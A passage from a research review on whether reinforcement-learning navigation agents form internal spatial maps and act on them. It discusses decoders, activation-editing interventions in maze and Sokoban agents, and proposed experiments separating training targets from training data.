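| Tortuosity | Length of the path through the latent states divided by the straight-line distance between its ends | Lower |

For example, if the latent states move 3 units in one direction and then 4 units at a right angle, the path is 7 units long and its ends are 5 apart, so its tortuosity is 1.4. A straight path has a tortuosity of 1. Across 30 runs for each setting, exploratory agents did better on all three measures. When the researchers trained the same network on the recorded paths of mice, paths that covered the maze more evenly also produced better organised latent states. The mouse result is a correlation, since the researchers did not control how the mice behaved.

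The agent experiment is good evidence that behaviour can change a learned map even when the training target stays the same. But the network received its current location at every step, so the measures show how it arranged spatial information, not whether it could infer its location. Muryy and colleagues found that position can be decoded even from a code whose distances bear little relation to distances in the room.

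The latent states also appear to come from each agent's own paths, so some of the difference may reflect where the researchers measured the network rather than what it had learned. Leading all the trained networks along the same paths would remove this problem. The exploratory agents also chose movements to reduce the network's uncertainty, which may give them an advantage over agents that wander.

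### Separating the target from the data

The studies differ in both respects, and also in whether the layout was new:

| Study | Training target | Who chose the movements | Layout in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wijmans and colleagues, blind agent | Reward | The agent | New |
| Mirowski and colleagues | Reward, depth and loop closure | The agent | Same as in training |
| Guo and colleagues | Future observations | A random program | Same as in training |
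| Gregor and colleagues, city | Future images | A program that walked between random places | New |
| Gornet and Thomson | Next image | A program that walked between random places | Same as in training |
| Shilova and colleagues | Next place and reward | The agent, exploring or seeking reward | Same as in training |

A fair experiment would combine two training targets with two sets of paths. Researchers would record paths from a reward-trained agent and from a program that walks between random places, in the same houses and for the same number of steps. On each set, they would train one network to predict future observations and an identical network to learn from reward. The reward networks would need an algorithm designed for recorded data, because PPO requires paths from the policy it is currently training.

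The researchers would then lead all four networks, and an untrained one, along the same paths in new houses, and train an identical decoder for each. If the two predictors retained the layout equally well and both reward networks retained less, the training target would explain the difference. If both networks trained on the random trips retained more than both trained on the reward-seeking paths, the data would explain it. Prediction might also help only when the paths are varied, in which case the two predictors would differ greatly.

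A simpler experiment with PPO would answer part of the question. While an agent learns from reward, a second network could receive the same observations and actions but learn only to predict. Any difference between their hidden states could then not be due to differences in the paths they were trained on.

None of the studies described here includes either version. Shilova et al. varied the behaviour but used the same target throughout. Guo et al., Gregor et al. and Gornet et al. compared targets on similar data, but none of those targets was reward. The foraging agents trained with and without an auxiliary loss come closest, because they moved in much the same way. The difference in their memories shows that the target can matter, but because the auxiliary loss used position labels, it doesn't show that predicting observations would have had the same effect.

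## Whether agents use the maps that can be decoded

A decoder can show that a hidden state contains some fact, but not that the agent acts on it, because the decoder plays no part in the agent's decisions. To find out what an agent uses, researchers have to change its memory and see whether its behavior changes.

### Facts that an agent stores and never uses

Suppose an agent starts at a random spot in a building and receives its starting coordinates, say (3, 7), only at the first step. An LSTM can retain them in two entries of its cell state, which keep their values as long as their forget gates stay at 1 and their input gates at 0. After 500 steps, a decoder could still recover (3, 7) without error. But if every weight leading from these two entries to the rest of the network is zero, overwriting them with (9, 1) would not change the agent's behavior. Training would not necessarily remove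 this unused information, since keeping it doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

Decoding accuracy is also a poor guide to how well an agent navigates. In Mirowski and colleagues' I-shaped maze, the plain LSTM agent's position was easier to decode than the positions of agents that scored more points.

The same doubt applies to the blind agent's floor plans. The agent might steer by a goal vector and a few remembered positions, while the information about walls is left over from earlier collisions and no longer affects its choices.

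### Changing one fact in the memory

An intervention tests this directly. Experimenters find a change v to the hidden state h that alters one fact, such as whether a doorway is free or blocked. They predict what the agent would do if it acted on the altered fact, and then run it from the state h + v. For comparison, they also run it from h + u, where u has the same length as v but points in a random direction. The size of the effect is

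P(predicted behaviour | h + v) − P(predicted behaviour | h + u).

If the agent avoids the doorway in 80% of runs with the edit and in 30% of runs with random changes, the effect is 50 percentage points. The prediction has to be specific because almost any large change to a network's memory makes it perform worse, so a general drop would not show that the agent had used the fact.

Random changes to the memory can be a weak comparison. In a hidden state of 3,072 numbers, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction, with a typical cosine of about 0.02, so a random change may have little effect because it mostly misses the directions that affect behaviour. A stricter comparison replaces part of the memory with values the network produced in another real situation where the fact being tested was the same.

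A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. If a network stores the same fact in several places, changing one copy may not affect the agent's behavior even though the agent relies on the fact.

Wijmans and colleagues changed whole memories rather than single facts within them. Their memory limits and the transplant show that the memory's contents are useful, but neither experiment identifies which part of the memory the first agent uses to steer. They acknowledge that they lack a complete mechanistic account of how the agent builds its map or what else it stores.

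### A route code in a maze agent

In 2025, Jin and Jia altered selected parts of an agent's memory. Their maze agent, a GRU with 128 units, kept its hidden state whenever it returned to the start. They trained it with an evolutionary method instead of a policy gradient. In each round, they created 100,000 slightly altered copies of the network, ranked them by the length of their final routes in 200 new mazes, and moved the weights towards those of the better copies. Training therefore rewarded the agent directly for shortening its route over repeated attempts.

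To find the parts of the memory related to the agent's path, Jin and Jia used canonical correlation analysis. If h is the hidden state and r is the list of 441 pixels in an image of the path, the method looks for weights a and b that maximise

corr(a · h, b · r).

The method then finds a second pair of weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, then a third, and so on. For example, suppose x is the agent's eastward progress, n is unrelated noise, and two hidden units hold x + n and n. Neither unit equals x, but the first minus the second does, so the method would find the weights 1 and −1 and a correlation of 1.

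Because the method searches for the best weights, it finds some correlation even in unrelated data. For 128 units and 441 pixels, 4,000 independent samples of pure noise would give a first correlation of about 0.5. Jin and Jia's first ten correlations were much higher, all above 0.8, although successive states along a repeated route are far from independent. They also report correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2 for random networks, but the caption to their comparison describes a random network whose correlations are strong in the first few pairs and drop rapidly from the fourth.

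According to the paper's introduction, perturbing the best-correlated dimensions doubled path length and halved success. The results section gives neither figure and instead reports how many steps the agent typically needed to settle on a stable route.

| Condition in the experiments by Jin and Jia | Steps to settle on a route |
|---|---|
| Normal run | about 250 |
| Agent given a hidden state from a near-optimal route | about 50 |
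| The same, with all but the best-correlated dimensions randomised | about 50 |
| The same, with only the best-correlated dimensions randomised | about 250 |

Randomising the best-correlated dimensions cancelled the benefit of the inserted memory, but it did not make the agent slower than in a normal run. The experiment is still informative because the same network produced and used the memory, whereas the transplant relied on a second, specially trained agent.

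Jin and Jia do not report random perturbations of equal size. They typically chose the 5 to 10 best-correlated dimensions, so the comparison in the third row probably randomised well over 100 others. The number of altered dimensions therefore cannot explain the result. But they do not state how large the changes were in either case, and the other dimensions may have little influence on any of the agent's behaviour.

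They conclude that the agent has built a compact "world model", which they define as a representation that predicts how the environment will change when the agent acts. The experiments do not support this conclusion. A stored route could explain the correlations, as discussed earlier, and could also explain the effects of the interventions if it controls the agent's movements. To test for a world model, they would have to check whether the hidden state predicts the outcome of moves the agent does not make, such as a step into a wall beside its route.

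Inserting a memory from one maze while the agent navigates another could show how literally it follows a stored route. If the best route in the first maze turns left after three cells, an agent that follows the route literally should try to turn left after three cells in the second maze, even if a wall is in the way.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, studied similar agents in mazes and video games, using several kinds of recurrent network and both evolutionary training and PPO. Once an agent had settled on a solution, its hidden state went through nearly the same cycle on each attempt. To measure the stability of these cycles, they ran two copies of an agent from slightly different states and averaged log(δ_{t+1}/δ_t) over many steps, where δ_t is the distance between the copies at step t. The average was negative for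 trained networks, meaning the copies drew together, and positive for random ones.

Li and colleagues attribute the cycles to repetition, because the network receives nearly the same observations after each return to the start. Such a cycle does not require a map, but it complicates interventions because the effect of a single edit may fade before the agent reaches the place where the edit should matter.

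### Moving the goal in a maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) edited a spatial fact in a convolutional network and predicted where the agent would go. Another group had trained the network with PPO to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The network receives an image of the whole maze at each step and has no memory of earlier steps. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 cells at the top right. When Mini and colleagues put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right.

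About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. Mini and colleagues found 11 grids with high values at the place corresponding to the cheese. They replaced these grids with ones the network had computed for a different maze, then checked which move the network preferred at the point where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, the preferred move changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when it had the cheese in the same place. This comparison is stricter than one with random noise, because the network computed both sets of replacement values.

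They could also redirect the agent by setting a single number in one grid to 5.5. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though some places were hard to target. To measure this control, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct path to the target. In mazes of 13 by 13 cells, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked even better, so other parts of the network must also have carried its location.

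These figures are averages per move, not the chance of completing the path. An agent that made each correct move with probability 0.647 would complete a ten-move path without deviating about 1% of the time, though it might still arrive by a less direct path. Mini and colleagues show the values for the unedited network as a coloured map instead of an average, so the improvement is hard to quantify.

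*how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends this work to an agent with several targets. It reports that the agent chooses among them using areas of strongly negative activation, which become much more positive as the agent collects things.

The experiments by Mini and colleagues show that an agent trained by reward can have an internal code for a place and act on that code. But the researchers edited the code for the goal's location, not the maze's layout. The agent could also see both at every step, so it did not have to remember either.

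### Rewriting a plan in Sokoban

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, edited the plans of an agent that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned from reward and had no separate model of the game. Its recurrent memory was a grid with 32 numbers per layer for each square of the board.

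Bush and colleagues trained linear decoders on the numbers in the memory that correspond to each square. The decoders predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They did far better than decoders that received the board itself, so the predictions depended on computation the agent's network had already done. When the experimenters made the agent wait for five steps before its first move, the decoded plans became more accurate, which suggests that the network was still improving its plans during the wait.

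To test whether the agent used these plans, they built levels with a short and a long solution. The agent normally chose the short one. A linear decoder has a list of weights w for each possible answer, and adding w to the memory makes that answer more likely:

g′ = g + w,

where g is the list of numbers for one square. Bush and colleagues added the weights for "never" on the short route and the weights for the required direction at the start of the long route. They repeated the edits to the short route at every step, so the edits could not simply fade. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The comparison used random vectors of similar length. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type.

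| Edited layer | Agent's path, decoder weights | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path, decoder weights | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effect is between 60 and 71 percentage points for the agent's own path. For the box's path, it ranges from 25 points in the first layer to 77 in the third. The random vectors probably succeeded at times because they disrupted the short route and left the agent with the long one. Some of them must have worked much better than others, since their results had a standard deviation of up to 38 points. The results are still strong evidence that the agent uses the decoded plans, because it solved the puzzles in the way the experimenters had chosen rather than merely performing worse.

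The Sokoban experiment is weaker evidence that agents use maps, because writing "never step here" into a memory of planned movements is close to giving the agent an instruction. Writing a wall into a map would give the agent only a fact about its surroundings, and it would have to work out a new route. The Sokoban agent could also see the whole board, so it did not need to remember a layout.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes how obstacles affect plans in another recurrent network that plays Sokoban. The network extends its plans step by step, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. When a plan reaches an obstacle, negative values appear in the memory and spread back along the plan, erasing its last few steps so that an alternative can form. Writing a negative value onto a free square would come closer to adding a false wall, although the obstacles in this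 game are also visible.

### Writing a wall into a navigation agent's memory

Researchers can study a decoded map without editing it by looking at its errors. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compares the moves of a language model agent in a grid with the best moves on the map decoded from its activations. On average, 82.5% of the moves were optimal on the decoded map. This figure alone is weak evidence that the agent uses the map, because an agent that ignored the map could also score well wherever the map was correct. The paper also counts moves that are mistakes in the real grid but correct on the decoded map. These moves are more informative, but the agent and the decoder could still make similar errors for separate reasons. The paper leaves the question of where to intervene in the model to future work.

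A direct test would give a PointGoal agent a false memory of a closed door and check whether it changes its route. Suppose a blind agent can reach its goal through door A or, by a slightly longer route, through door B. The experimenters build two copies of the house that differ only in whether A is closed. In both, a program leads the agent to A, makes it try to step through, and brings it back to the same spot with the same heading after the same number of steps. The experimenters then copy the hidden state from the agent in the house with A closed into the agent in the house with A open. If the agent acts on its memory of the closed door, it should head for B. A blind agent suits this test because it can't see that A is open.

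The swap would show that the agent uses its memory of the door, but not that it uses the part a decoder reads. To test that part, the experimenters could train a linear decoder to tell from the hidden state whether A is open. If w is the decoder's list of weights and d is the difference between the two hidden states, they would add only the component of d along w,

v = ((d · w) / (w · w)) w.

If this small edit also sent the agent to B, the agent would be using the decoded information. The controls should include random changes of the same length and the same kind of edit for a door on neither route. The experimenters could also erase a real wall from the memory, which should make the agent try to walk through that wall.

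Even then, the agent might have stored only a note that door A had failed, not a map. Changing the goal could help to distinguish the two. The blind agent receives the goal's coordinates at every step, so the experimenters could change them at the same time as the memory. A false wall on a map should affect every route that crosses it, from either side, and leave other routes unchanged, whereas a note tied to one decision should affect only that decision. The experimenters would need to interpret the result with some care, because the agent never experienced a change of goal during training.

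Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a PointGoal agent would plan a route around a wall that exists only in its memory. In the closest experiment, Dwivedi and colleagues averaged out the units most useful for decoding nearby free floor, which had almost no effect on a camera agent's success. Their method removed information about the surroundings but did not replace it with false information, so it could not answer this question.
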